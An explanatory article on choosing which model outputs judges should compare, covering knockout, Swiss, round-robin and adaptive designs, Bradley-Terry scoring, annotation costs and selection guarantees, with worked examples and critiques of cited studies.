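# Choosing which model outputs humans should compare: knockout, Swiss, round-robin and adaptive designs

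## The allocation problem and the basic designs

Much of what people ask language models to write, such as an explanation, a poem or a legal memo, has no answer key. Developers therefore show judges two outputs (responses of a model to a prompt) and ask which is better. In evaluation, these judgments help to decide which output or which model is better. In training, developers use them for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first fit a reward model to the judgments to predict which output people will prefer, then adjust the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. For both uses, a pool of outputs contains more pairs than anyone can pay judges to read. The budget is the number of judgments the money can buy, and a design is a rule for allocating those judgments by deciding which pairs to show and how often.

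### Why human judgments are scarce

A single preference label costs little, but collecting a full dataset can take months or cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a report on a series of reward models, estimates that a human-labeled pair costs $0.10 to $0.70 and takes 10 seconds to 5 minutes. Its labeling took fewer than 20 trained annotators roughly nine months. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* prices a smaller contract with a data vendor at about $500,000, with weekly batches delivered over about six weeks. Buyers can expect to discard a good part of the early batches. Vendors are also short of qualified people, and buyers need to book mathematics or coding work weeks ahead.

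Comparisons take much more time and money when the judges must be experts. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, had professionals from 44 occupations compare work products such as spreadsheets and slide decks, without telling them which came from a model and which from a human expert. One comparison took over an hour on average. The plan was nine comparisons per task for each model on 220 tasks, which makes 1,980 comparisons and about 2,000 hours of expert time per model. In medicine, *Metric Match* (2026) cites a rate of up to $500 an hour for oncologists.

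AI judges, language models that give judgments in place of people, cost far less than human annotators. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) lists prices from about one cent to about four dollars per 1,000 pairs, while the Skywork annotators would have cost $100 to $700. But someone still has to check AI judges against human judgments. The automated grader for GDPval agreed with human experts 66 percent of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71 percent of the time. Although these rates are close, Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts.

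Buying more labels does not reliably help either, because the choice of pairs matters. In the Skywork project, adding 12 million uncurated preference pairs to a small starting set brought almost no improvement, whereas adding curated pairs helped steadily.

### Comparing instead of scoring

Scoring each output on its own would avoid the problem of choosing pairs, since sixteen outputs would need only sixteen scores, but people use scales differently. When human annotators rated aesthetic quality in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), individual annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their shares of extreme scores from 10 to 81 percent. When annotators compared pairs, their rankings were somewhat closer to the group's consensus, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.92, compared with 0.71 to 0.87 for scores.

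In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran seven experiments, each with 100 paid online workers, who were randomly assigned to score items numerically or compare them in pairs. For the areas of circles, 6 percent of direct comparisons were wrong, versus 18 percent of comparisons derived from numerical scores. For distances between cities, the error rates were 17 percent for comparing and 46 percent for scoring, and the median worker took 84 seconds to compare and 305 to score. Rating advertising taglines was the task most like judging model outputs, and comparing improved agreement only slightly there. Workers contradicted one another in 29 percent of direct comparisons and 31 percent of those derived from scores, though comparing was still faster.

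A comparison yields only one bit of information, while a score from 0 to 100 can yield several. Shah and colleagues show that comparisons give better final estimates than scores only if their noise is low enough, and advise first trying both methods on a few items with known answers.

Ratings and comparisons may not measure the same thing. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected human ratings and human comparisons of the same outputs and found that they disagreed for 58 percent of 500 pairs. Some of these disagreements were not reversals but pairs with equal ratings where the comparison produced a preference. Annotators tended to give higher ratings to denser answers, but to favor accuracy when they saw two answers side by side. Lambert's *Lecture 8* reports that almost everyone still trains on pairwise choices and keeps ratings as supplementary data.

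### From judgments to scores

Most designs need some way to turn wins and losses into an order. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that each output has a hidden score and that the chance of winning a comparison depends only on the difference of the two scores. If output A has score a and output B has score b, then

P(A beats B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)).

If three outputs have scores 2, 1 and 0, the first beats the second 73 percent of the time, and the second beats the third equally often. Those two rates imply that the first beats the third 88 percent of the time, even if nobody compares that pair, which is why a design can leave most pairs out. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding the same number to every score leaves these percentages unchanged. Chess's Elo ratings express the same idea in other units. *Maximizing the efficiency of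 human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) gives a 64 percent chance of winning for a lead of 100 points and about 90 percent for 400.

How much repetition helps depends on the kind of error. Independent noise is error that varies from one judgment to the next, so repetition averages it out. Correlated noise is error that several judgments share, for example because of a common taste for long answers, and repetition removes only part of it. Adversarial noise consists of wrong answers from someone who wants a particular result.

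Most of the theory assumes the first kind. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018), a survey of comparison algorithms, treats each judgment as an independent draw with a fixed probability. Under that assumption, the number of judgments needed to settle a pair depends on the gap, which is the distance of the win probability from one half. After 100 judgments of one pair, the observed share of wins has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, which is just enough to tell a true 60 percent from a coin toss. Doing the same for a true 51 percent, where the gap is one tenth as large, takes about 10,000 judgments, a hundred times as many.

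### What "best" means

The Bradley-Terry model puts all outputs on one line, so the best is simply the one with the highest score. Groups of people do not always have preferences that fit on a line. Suppose 100 judges read outputs A, B and C. Forty-five rank them A, B, C; 25 rank them B, C, A; and 30 rank them C, A, B. Every judge is consistent, yet the majorities run in a circle:

| Output | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Opponents beaten | Borda score |
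|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 75% | 45% | 1 | 0.600 |
| B | 25% | – | 70% | 1 | 0.475 |
| C | 55% | 30% | – | 1 | 0.425 |

No set of scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can represent a group's majority preferences only when they contain no such cycle.

Three definitions of the winner are in common use, and they give different results for this pool. A Condorcet winner beats every other output more than half the time, and this pool has none. A Copeland winner beats the largest number of other outputs. At least one always exists, but here all three outputs tie with one victory each. The Borda winner has the highest Borda score, which is an output's average chance of beating each of the others. Here the Borda winner is A, although 55 of the 100 judges prefer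 C to A.

The definitions can also disagree when a Condorcet winner exists. In *Sparse Dueling Bandits*, Jamieson, Katariya and colleagues (2015) describe a case where one option beats every other 51 percent of the time, and a second loses narrowly to the first but always beats the rest. In a pool of 16, the first has a Borda score of 0.51 and the second about 0.97. Jamieson and colleagues think the second should win, partly because a small error in the measured win rates can stop the first from being identified as the Condorcet winner. But people asked to choose between just these two would pick the first, and *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (2015) treats that as a good reason to insist on the Condorcet winner when there is one. The definitions also disagree outside constructed examples. In the same paper's tests on win rates between web-search ranking methods, the Copeland and Borda winners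 coincided only about 51 percent of the time.

Adding copies of an option to the pool can also change the set of Copeland winners, as *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015) notes. If the pool above held a second copy of C, B would have two wins and become the only Copeland winner, while A and B would tie on Borda score at 0.55. This could easily happen in practice, because several samples from one model can be near-copies. The Stanford course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* recommends using the Condorcet definition when head-to-head dominance matters and Borda when overall popularity matters.

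### Four goals

Whoever chooses which outputs to compare also has to decide what the judgments are for, because a comparison that is useful for one purpose can be useless for another.

When the goal is to find the best output, for instance to choose one answer to send to a user, judges need to spend their time on outputs that could be the best, because the order among clearly worse ones doesn't matter.

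When the goal is to find the worst output, such as a harmful answer that a model rarely gives, the useful comparisons are among the weakest outputs. Comparing two good answers contributes almost nothing to the search.

Ranking the whole pool takes many more comparisons than finding the best output, because it requires settling every pair of neighbors in the ranking, including pairs with tiny gaps. Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe results for the case where, whenever A is better than B and B is better than C, A beats C by at least the larger of the other two margins. The number of comparisons needed to find a nearly best output then grows in proportion to the size of the pool, while the number needed for a nearly correct ranking can, in the worst case, grow with the square of that size. With ten times as many outputs, finding a nearly best one takes about ten times as many comparisons,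 and ranking them all takes up to a hundred times as many.

When comparisons are used to train a reward model or a policy (the language model that produces the outputs), the goal is instead for the model to learn as much as possible for prompts outside the data. The outputs in the pool no longer matter once training is over. Lambert points out that a model can learn from a pair in which both answers are wrong, because the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative. The outputs should still come from the model in training or a closely related one. A pair from the middle of the ranking may be worth judging, even though it doesn't help find the best or worst output.

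### Three designs on sixteen outputs

The basic designs come from sport. With 16 outputs and one judgment per match, their costs differ by a factor of eight:

| Design | Rule | Judgments | Matches per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round-robin | Every output meets every other | 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 | 15 |
| Knockout | The loser of each match drops out | 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15 | 1 to 4 |
| Swiss, four rounds | Outputs with similar results so far meet; none drops out | 4 × 8 = 32 | 4 |

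The round-robin is the only one of the three designs that covers every pair, so an output's share of wins directly estimates its Borda score. With 15 judgments per output, the standard error of that estimate can reach 13 percentage points, so outputs with true Borda scores of 0.5 and 0.6 will often finish in the wrong order. With only one judgment per pair, it is also impossible to tell whether a cycle in the results is real or due to chance. Many of the 120 judgments go to pairs with an obvious answer, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the pool size. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos count 4,950 pairs for 100 items. Because the list of pairs is known from the start, many judges can work through it at once, while the other two designs make them wait for the results of each round.

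A knockout among 16 outputs takes 15 judgments, the fewest that can eliminate 15 outputs one at a time, but its result is unreliable. Suppose the best output beats any opponent 73 percent of the time, a lead of one point on the Bradley-Terry scale. Its chance of winning the four matches in a row that it needs is 29 percent. If seven judges decide each match by majority and their noise is independent, the chance rises to 69 percent. This takes 105 judgments, still fewer than a single round-robin.

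Even without upsets, a knockout establishes little beyond which output is best. With a random draw, the second-best output has a 7 in 15 chance of landing in the same half as the best and so missing the final. Eight outputs leave after one match each, and the worst is among them, but the results don't show which one it is. When preferences form a cycle, the draw can decide the winner. If A, B and C from the example above play a knockout and the majority settles each match, whichever output sits out the first match wins.

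A Swiss tournament needs about twice as many comparisons as a knockout, but every output plays four matches, so an early loss does not eliminate an output. If each round pairs only outputs with equal records, one output always finishes with four wins, four with three, six with two, four with one and one with none. This gives one candidate for the best output and one for the worst, each based on only four judgments. The six in the middle can be separated only by the strength of their opponents. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos describe the same weakness in larger pools, where the Swiss method sorts the top and the bottom but leaves the middle unclear.

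All three designs fix the number of judgments per match in advance, whether the match is close or lopsided. Dueling bandits and active ranking do not. A dueling bandit algorithm repeatedly picks two options to compare and uses the result to pick the next two. It is usually designed to keep regret low, where regret is the total loss from showing options worse than the best one. This suits a service whose users are the judges, because they have to read whatever it shows them. Active ranking treats every comparison as the same amount of work and stops when the data establish the top group or the full order with a chosen confidence. The usual guarantees assume independent noise, so a bias that all judges share can produce a wrong answer with high confidence. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) extends the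 idea from outputs to whole models and lets the algorithm choose the prompts as well as the pairs. In synthetic and real-world tests, the algorithm produced accurate full rankings with about 7 to 22 percent of the total evaluation budget.

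## Round-robin, Swiss and random pairing on 100 simulated outputs

Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos compared round-robin, Swiss and random pairing in a simulation. They created 100 outputs and drew a hidden value for each from a normal distribution with mean 1,000 and standard deviation 200. A formula decided each comparison in place of human or AI judges. Because they knew the true values, they could grade each design by the correlation between its estimates and those values, with 1 as a perfect result.

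The simulated judge calls a tie with a probability that falls from a third when two outputs have equal values to about 12 percent when they are 200 points apart. If there is no tie, the Elo formula gives each output's chance of winning.

The baseline was random pairing, the usual practice in RLHF, with a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the results. The simulations also included random pairs and full round-robins scored in two simpler ways, by counting wins or by keeping a running Elo rating.

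### Swiss pairing step by step

The Swiss design in the simulation works as follows:

1. Every output starts with a rating of 1,000.
2. The algorithm groups outputs with the same rating, shuffles each group and pairs off its members. In the first round there is only one group, so the pairs are random.
3. The judge decides each match. The result S is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss.
4. After the round, each rating changes by K × (S − E), where E is the result that the two ratings predicted and K sets the size of the step.
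5. The rounds continue until no two outputs share a rating.

Suppose K is 32, a common value in chess. Two outputs with equal ratings each have an expected result of 0.5, so the winner rises from 1,000 to 1,016 and the loser falls to 984. If there are no ties, the second round has 25 matches among the winners and 25 among the losers, leaving 25 outputs on 1,032, 50 on 1,000 and 25 on 968. The tournament ends after 450 to 550 judgments. Each output plays about ten matches, compared with 99 in a round-robin.

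The middle of the ranking can stay unclear even when every judgment is correct, as *The efficacy-competitiveness frontier in the Swiss system* (2026) notes for eight players and three rounds.

Elo ratings also depend on the order of matches. To reduce this problem, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos tried using part of the budget on random pairs before switching to Swiss rounds. An even split worked best on average, but at low budgets it still did worse than random pairs with a Bradley-Terry fit.

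### Why an even match carries the most information

Swiss InfoGain, the paper's variant, changes the pairing step. For every possible pair, it estimates p, the chance that the first output wins, and ranks the pairs by p(1 − p). It can pair outputs from different rating groups if the result looks uncertain enough.

The reasoning is that a judgment teaches little if its result is already predictable. The authors start from entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, and use p(1 − p) as a simple approximation to it. Under the Bradley-Terry model, p(1 − p) is also exactly proportional to the statistical information that one judgment gives about the difference between two scores. With the usual Elo formula, the values are:

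| Difference in value | Chance that the better output wins | p(1 − p) | Judgments worth one even match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 1 |
| 100 | 64% | 0.230 | 1.1 |
| 200 | 76% | 0.183 | 1.4 |
| 400 | 91% | 0.083 | 3 |
| 800 | 99% | 0.010 | 26 |

Very lopsided matches yield little information, but moderately uneven ones yield almost as much as even ones. Across all pairs in a pool with this spread of values, p(1 − p) averages about 0.17, compared with 0.25 for a perfectly even match. So even a design that always found perfectly even matches would get only about one and a half times as much information from each judgment as random pairing.

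The rule also ignores ties. A third of the simulated judgments between equal outputs are ties, and a tie between two outputs with the same rating changes neither rating. If a tie counts as half a win, a match between outputs about 100 points apart is more informative than one between equal outputs.

### Results

In the first experiment, a full round-robin with win counts reached a correlation of about 0.96 using 4,950 judgments. Of the other designs, which had about 550 judgments each, only the pure Swiss tournament and Swiss InfoGain consistently beat random pairs with a Bradley-Terry fit. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos report that Swiss InfoGain even beat the round-robin.

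The second experiment varied the budget from 500 to 20,000 judgments and averaged the results over 100 random seeds. Swiss InfoGain led over most of this range. Round-robin with win counts clearly overtook it only above 15,000 judgments (about three full round-robins). Random pairs with a Bradley-Terry fit clearly overtook Swiss InfoGain only above 17,500 judgments and caught up with round-robin at 20,000.

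### How well the result holds up

It is unclear how many judgments Swiss InfoGain used. The reported figure for the first experiment is about 550, which is the basis for the claim that it needs nine times less data than a round-robin. For the second experiment, the reported average is fewer than 2,500. The reported efficiency gains of 83 percent over round-robin and 86 percent over random pairing come from comparing 2,500 judgments with 15,000 and 17,500.

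If the noise in the judgments follows the usual Elo formula, 550 judgments are too few to beat a correlation of 0.96. Each output gets 11 matches, and even if all 11 were evenly matched and the opponents' values were known, its rating would have a standard error of about 105 points. If the true values have a standard deviation of 200, that limits the correlation to about 0.89. With 2,500 judgments, the standard error can fall to about 49 points and the correlation can reach 0.97. The higher count is therefore more plausible, and it means that Swiss InfoGain used about half as many judgments as one round-robin, rather than a ninth.

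However, the paper describes the noise in three ways. The text gives the usual Elo percentages, which come from a base-10 formula. The printed formula uses base e, which gives a win probability of only 56 percent for a 100-point lead and 73 percent for a 400-point lead. The pseudocode draws its results from a third formula, which doesn't divide the difference by 400. With that formula, a 5-point lead wins more than 99 percent of the time, and about 99 percent of random pairs are at least that far apart.

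The figure of 550 would be plausible if judgments were almost noiseless, because sorting 100 outputs takes at least 525 yes-or-no answers. Such judgments would also favor adaptive designs, because a sorting procedure can use each reliable answer to choose the next comparison, while random pairing may take thousands of judgments to compare a given pair of neighbors in the ranking.

The reported results suggest which formula the paper used. One round-robin with win counts should produce a correlation of about 0.97 under base 10 and 0.92 under base e, so the reported 0.96 points to base 10. The runs also probably contained real noise, because round-robin overtook Swiss InfoGain after about three repetitions, and repeating a noiseless round-robin would add nothing. The paper's code, linked on GitHub, should settle the question.

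If the noise did follow the base-10 formula, better pairing alone can't explain the sevenfold advantage over random pairing, since an even match is only about one and a half times as informative as a random one. A weak baseline may be part of the explanation. In the pseudocode, the Bradley-Terry fit starts with every score at zero and takes only 20 small steps. With 550 judgments, the fit is still well short of the best one after those steps.

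The pseudocode for Swiss InfoGain is also incomplete. It sorts all 4,950 pairs by p(1 − p) and plays them all in every round, so a single round would exceed either reported budget. The text mentions discarding uninformative pairs, but the pseudocode has no step or cutoff for doing so. The formula for p is written in terms of the true values, although the text implies that the algorithm used estimates, as a real project would have to.

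The grading method also puts round-robin at a disadvantage. When the order is perfect, win counts are evenly spaced, while the true values bunch in the middle. If the correlation is the ordinary Pearson one, as the notation suggests, a perfect order from win counts would score only about 0.98. A design that uses Elo ratings could score higher without ordering the outputs any better. A correlation over all 100 outputs also doesn't show which design is best at finding the best or worst output.

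The simulated judgments are easier to rank from than real ones because the judges' errors are independent and their preferences never form a cycle. Adaptive pairing can also make scores look more reliable than they are, and this simulation was not designed to detect that. The result supports Swiss pairing when the budget is small, but it doesn't show how much a project with human judges would save.

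### Swiss rounds with AI judges

Several evaluations from 2026 used Swiss pairing on real model outputs, with AI judges. *PSYCHEPASS* (Chen, Wan and colleagues, 2026) ranked 12 language models as psychological counselors. Each model talked with the same 100 simulated clients. The tournament had four rounds of six matches, and each match compared two models on all 100 clients twice, with their order swapped the second time. That made 4,800 comparisons on 24 pairings, where a full round-robin would have needed 66 pairings.

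To check the method, Chen and colleagues ran both a Swiss tournament and a round-robin on six of the models. Each model took part in 600 comparisons in the Swiss tournament and 1,000 in the round-robin, and the final ratings did not differ significantly. This is encouraging, but the check was an easier test than the main tournament because each model played enough Swiss matches to meet three of its five possible opponents, compared with at most four of eleven in the main tournament.

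They also asked two experienced human counselors to judge 30 cases, each on four aspects of counseling. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance:

| Models compared | AI judge and each expert | The two experts |
|---|---|---|
| One strong, one weak | 1.00 and 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Both weak | 0.75 and 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Both strong | 0.58 and 0.57 | 0.85 |

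Swiss pairing matches models of similar strength, so it uses more of the budget on the comparisons where this AI judge agreed least with experts. The p(1 − p) rule has the same problem because it favors pairs with uncertain results, whether the uncertainty arises because the outputs are equally good or because the judge is bad at comparing them.

Presentation order can also decide close matches. When Chen and colleagues only swapped the order of the two models, the model in one position won 56.8 percent of comparisons and the model in the other won 37.5 percent. They narrowed the gap to 47.4 versus 46.0 percent by splitting the conversations into stages and alternating which model came first.

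A larger pool needs more rounds if the order of its middle items matters. For each of 1,000 mathematics problems, *SABER-Math* (Georgiev, Drencheva and colleagues, 2026) used Swiss pairing to grade a pool of 150 problems by their relevance to it. Each pool went through 20 rounds, although eight would be enough to leave only one problem undefeated. No pair met twice, and a Bradley-Terry model turned the AI judge's answers into scores. The 20 rounds took 1,500 judgments per pool, or 13 percent of the 11,175 in a full round-robin.

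Swiss results can also serve as a training signal. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model on travel-planning tasks by generating groups of eight outputs and rewarding each according to its place in a tournament. For eight outputs, a Swiss tournament needs 12 matches and a round-robin needs 28. AI judges compared the model's answers with fixed reference answers. The model's win rate rose from 16.4 percent before training to 28.3 percent with Swiss tournaments or 32.9 percent with round-robins.

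Nearly all of that gap came from one of the five task types, searching for nearby places, where the win rates were 43.0 and 66.3 percent. On the other four, the two designs averaged 24.6 and 24.5 percent. The overall gap is therefore weak evidence that Swiss tournaments generally give a worse training signal.

### Keeping track of who has met

The simulated Swiss tournament keeps no record of past matches, so the same two outputs can meet repeatedly. In *HumorRank*, Ajayi and Mitra (2026) used a version that takes past matches into account. They ranked nine language models by their jokes, using two AI judges and two sets of prompts, one of 300 and one of 400.

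In each round, the algorithm sorts the models by a provisional score and starts with the highest one still unmatched. It looks for opponents with similar scores and prefers the one that model has met least often. If no suitable opponent remains, it chooses the least-played model available. It uses the provisional scores only for pairing. Once the budget runs out, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to all the results at once produces the final ranking, so the order of the matches no longer affects it.

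The final fit matters because the models face opponents of different strength. In the smallest Swiss tournament on the 300 prompts, GPT OSS 120B finished third despite winning only 36 percent of its matches, while HumorGen-7B won 67 percent and finished sixth. In the full round-robin, GPT OSS 120B was sixth and HumorGen-7B was fourth, so with this few matches the fit misplaced both of them.

A full round-robin took 36 comparisons per prompt. Ajayi and Mitra compared it with Swiss tournaments that used 12 or 8. The table shows how many of the 36 pairs of models changed places relative to the full round-robin, according to the published ranks from the main AI judge:

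| Comparisons per prompt | Share of full budget | Pairs reversed, 300 prompts | Pairs reversed, 400 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 33% | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 22% | 5 | 5 |

For the 300 prompts and 12 comparisons, three reversals correspond to a Kendall rank correlation of 0.83, although the paper reports 0.89. The first, eighth and ninth places never changed, and all the reversals were among the models in second to seventh place. Cutting the budget by two thirds therefore changed the ranking only slightly more than replacing the main AI judge with the second one, which reversed two pairs in the full round-robin.

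Ajayi and Mitra also simulated much larger pools, using judges that follow the Bradley-Terry model. With 100 contestants and 150 comparisons per prompt, the ranking's Kendall correlation with the true order was 0.97. But 150 yes-or-no answers can't determine the order of 100 contestants that precisely. Either the simulation covered many prompts or something else in its set-up helped the ranking, so the result doesn't show a saving in total judgments.

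As a check on the AI judges, three people judged 90 pairs in which both jokes were funny. They agreed only moderately with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Adding the main AI judge left this almost unchanged, at 0.43. Unlike the counseling experts, these people often disagreed about close pairs, so more human judges would not necessarily have given a clear answer.

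Agreement between judges can also be misleading when they all see the same limited set of pairs. On the 400 prompts, the two AI judges produced identical rankings with 8 comparisons per prompt, but not with 12 or 36. With 8, both judges ranked HumorGen-7B sixth, but in the full round-robin one ranked it third and the other fourth.

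## Knockout and league selection of a single best answer

*A Simple and Provable Scaling Law for the Test-Time Compute* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2024) analyzes two designs for finding one good answer to send to a user. (This is a different group from the Chen and colleagues who ranked AI counselors.) A model writes N outputs for a problem with right and wrong answers, and the design succeeds if it returns any correct one.

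In the knockout, a random draw pairs the outputs, a judge compares each pair K times, and the output preferred in the majority of comparisons advances. A knockout among N outputs has N − 1 matches, so it requires K(N − 1) judgments.

Chen and colleagues added the league after the first version of their paper, from November 2024. In the league, no output is eliminated. Each output is compared with K random opponents, and the one with the highest share of wins becomes the answer. This takes K × N judgments for N outputs. If every output is compared with every other, the league is a round-robin, and its winner is the output with the highest measured Borda score.

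### The knockout bound

The knockout's guarantee rests on two assumptions about the problem at hand. The model must have some chance p_gen of writing a correct output. And whenever a correct output meets an incorrect one, each judgment must favor the correct one with a probability of at least p_comp, which is above one half. If the judgments are also independent, then

P(final answer is wrong) ≤ (1 − p_gen)^N + log₂N × e^(−2K(p_comp − 0.5)²),

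with log₂N rounded up to a whole number.

The first term is the chance that the pool contains no correct output. The second comes from following one correct output's path through the bracket. If it meets another correct output, a correct one advances whatever the judges decide. If it meets an incorrect one, the majority gets the match wrong with a probability of at most e^(−2K(p_comp − 0.5)²), by Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the chance that an average of independent draws strays far from its expected value. Mistakes elsewhere in the bracket don't affect this path, so it ends in a correct answer unless one of its roughly log₂N matches goes wrong. Adding up the bounds for those matches gives the second term.

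A popular alternative is to return the most common final answer, but this fails whenever a wrong answer is more common than the right one. A knockout can still pick the right answer in that case. For one engineering question about the resistance of a machine's winding, most of the model's outputs were wrong. But when the same model compared a wrong solution with a right one, it chose the right one and identified the error in the other, which had treated the conductors as connected in parallel instead of in series.

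### Sixteen outputs, a quarter of them correct

Suppose that N is 16, each output has a 25 percent chance of being correct, and each judgment is 70 percent accurate. The winner of a match is correct if both outputs were correct, or if exactly one was and the majority chose it. So if a share p of the outputs in one round are correct, and the majority picks the correct output with probability q, the share in the next round is

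p² + 2p(1 − p)q.

With one judgment per match, q is 0.7, and the share rises from 0.25 to 0.325, 0.413, 0.510 and 0.610. Fifteen judgments therefore raise the chance of a correct answer from 25 to 61 percent.

To keep the failure rate at or below 5 percent, Chen and colleagues allot 2.5 percent to each of the two terms in their bound. Sixteen outputs are enough to keep the first term within its share, since all sixteen are wrong only 1 percent of the time. The second term then requires K = 64, or 960 judgments.

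The bound is loose. With 13 judgments per match, Hoeffding's inequality allows the majority to be wrong up to 35 percent of the time, while the binomial distribution gives 6 percent. Using binomial probabilities in the second term reduces K to 31 and the total to 465. The argument also follows a single correct output, although the pool has four on average. The round-by-round formula takes all of them into account:

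| Judgments per match | Total judgments | Majority right when one output is correct | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 70% | 61% |
| 3 | 45 | 78% | 76% |
| 5 | 75 | 84% | 84% |
| 7 | 105 | 87% | 89% |
| 13 | 195 | 94% | 95% |
| 64 | 960 | over 99.9% | 99% |

Under the same assumptions, 195 judgments are therefore enough, about a fifth of what the bound requires.

### The league bound

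The league needs a different assumption. Some correct outputs must have an average win rate, against whatever the model tends to write, that is higher than every incorrect output's by at least Δ. If the model writes one of these strong correct outputs with probability p_s, the chance of a wrong answer is at most

(1 − p_s)^N + 2N × e^(−KΔ²/8) + 2N × e^(−(N − 1)Δ²/8).

The first term is again the chance that the pool contains no good output. The second covers bad luck in the sampled opponents and judgments, and the third covers a pool unrepresentative of what the model usually writes. If neither of these last two problems occurs, every measured win rate is within Δ/2 of its true value, so a strong correct output finishes above all the incorrect ones.

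This bound is useless for a pool of 16 because its third term exceeds 1, the maximum for any probability. The term is 4.9 even with Δ = 1, and extra judgments can't reduce it because it doesn't depend on K. If all incorrect outputs are evenly matched, Δ is 0.2 in the example above. The third term is then about 30, and it falls below 1 only when the pool reaches about 1,600 outputs.

A league can still work well with 16 outputs. If four are correct, each correct output wins an average of 9.9 comparisons in a full round-robin of 120 judgments, and each incorrect one wins 6.7, with a standard deviation of just under 2.

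### Which wrong answers defeat which design

The knockout guarantee fails if even one incorrect output beats correct ones more than half the time, because a correct output may meet it in any round. The league only requires the correct output to do well on average, so it can still work when there are a few such pairs. It fails when an incorrect output has an unusually high average win rate, for instance because it almost always beats a common weak answer.

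Chen and colleagues give a small example of each. A model writes the correct answer A 20 percent of the time, the incorrect answer B 20 percent and the incorrect answer C 60 percent:

| | League fails | Knockout fails |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 60% | 40% |
| A beats C | 60% | 90% |
| B beats C | 90% | 50% |
| Average win rate of A | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Average win rate of B | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Average win rate of C | 0.40 | 0.42 |

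In the first case, A beats both rivals, so a knockout with enough judgments per match selects A, while a league selects B because B beats C easily. In the second case, B usually beats A, but A has the best average.

Collecting more judgments per match can make the second case worse. In a knockout among 16 outputs, A wins 58 percent of the time with one judgment per match. A wins only 29 percent of the time when each match has so many judgments that the more likely winner always advances, because B no longer loses to A by luck.

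A larger pool also does harm if the judge prefers incorrect outputs to correct ones more often than not. With 40 percent accuracy and one judgment per match, four rounds reduce the chance of selecting a correct answer from 25 to 12 percent.

### Tests with AI judges

Chen and colleagues tested the designs on GPQA (graduate-level science), MATH-500 (mathematics) and 1,400 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, 100 from each of 14 subjects. The main models were Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, separately and mixed. The models both wrote and judged the outputs. The knockout pools had up to 64 outputs and the league pools up to 16.

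Accuracy rose with the size of the pool, and the knockout improved even QwQ-32B, a model that already reasons at length before answering. In the first version's tests on MMLU-Pro, the gains were larger in mathematics and engineering than in psychology, probably because a judge can check two lines of reasoning against each other, but comparing them doesn't help much if the model lacks the relevant fact.

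Each curve comes from a single run per model and dataset and has no error bars. Each point for 16 outputs averages four parts of the full bracket, but each point for 64 outputs uses only one bracket per question. Outputs counted as correct if their final answer was right, so some "correct" outputs had faulty reasoning and may have deserved to lose.

Raising K hardly helped. Two judgments per match were enough for a single model and four for the mix, which is just enough to show each judging model the pair in both orders. The judges ran at a low temperature, a setting that makes a model give nearly the same answer each time, so a third or fourth judgment added little. The bound, in contrast, assumes that every judgment is a fresh, independent draw. (A later section, "Errors that judges share", deals with how much such repeats are worth.)

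Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, got more out of extra judgments by varying the question. In their knockouts among eight outputs, five AI judges vote on each match, and each considers one aspect, such as factual accuracy or logical soundness. For comparison, they also ran knockouts with one general judgment per match and with five. The table shows the accuracy of the selected answers when GPT-5.2 wrote the outputs and the smaller GPT-5-mini judged them:

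| Benchmark | One general judgment | Five general judgments | Five aspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 66.7% | 69.3% | 82.7% |
| HMMT (competition mathematics) | 28.0% | 31.2% | 39.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (hard academic questions) | 10.3% | 11.0% | 15.0% |
| Chess validity (legal moves) | 59.3% | 61.7% | 70.0% |

Repeating the general question added at most about 3 points. With the same number of judgments, asking about five aspects added 4 to 13 more.

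Often the pool contained no correct output, so no design could have selected one. With pools of 16, GPT-5.2 wrote no correct output for 57 percent of the HMMT problems, while the knockout failed to select a correct output that was in the pool for only 1 percent. On Humanity's Last Exam, the figures were 72 and 13 percent. For these problems, the first term of the bound matters most, and more judgments can't reduce it.

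### What a longer tournament adds

Guan and Du also compared tournament formats on 300 chess problems that ask for a legal destination square. Again there were eight outputs by GPT-5.2 and five AI judges per match. In double elimination, an output drops out after its second loss:

| Design | Matches | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| One output, no selection | 0 | 57.3% |
| Knockout | 7 | 70.0% |
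| Swiss, three rounds | 12 | 70.3% |
| Double elimination | 14 or 15 | 72.3% |
| Round-robin | 28 | 75.7% |
| Perfect selection | – | 80.0% |

They conclude that the knockout captures most of the available signal. With the single output as the baseline, however, the knockout achieves 56 percent of the possible gain and the round-robin achieves 81 percent. The round-robin's 21 extra matches per problem led to 17 more correct answers out of 300, which may justify the extra matches when the judges are AIs but not when they are experts.

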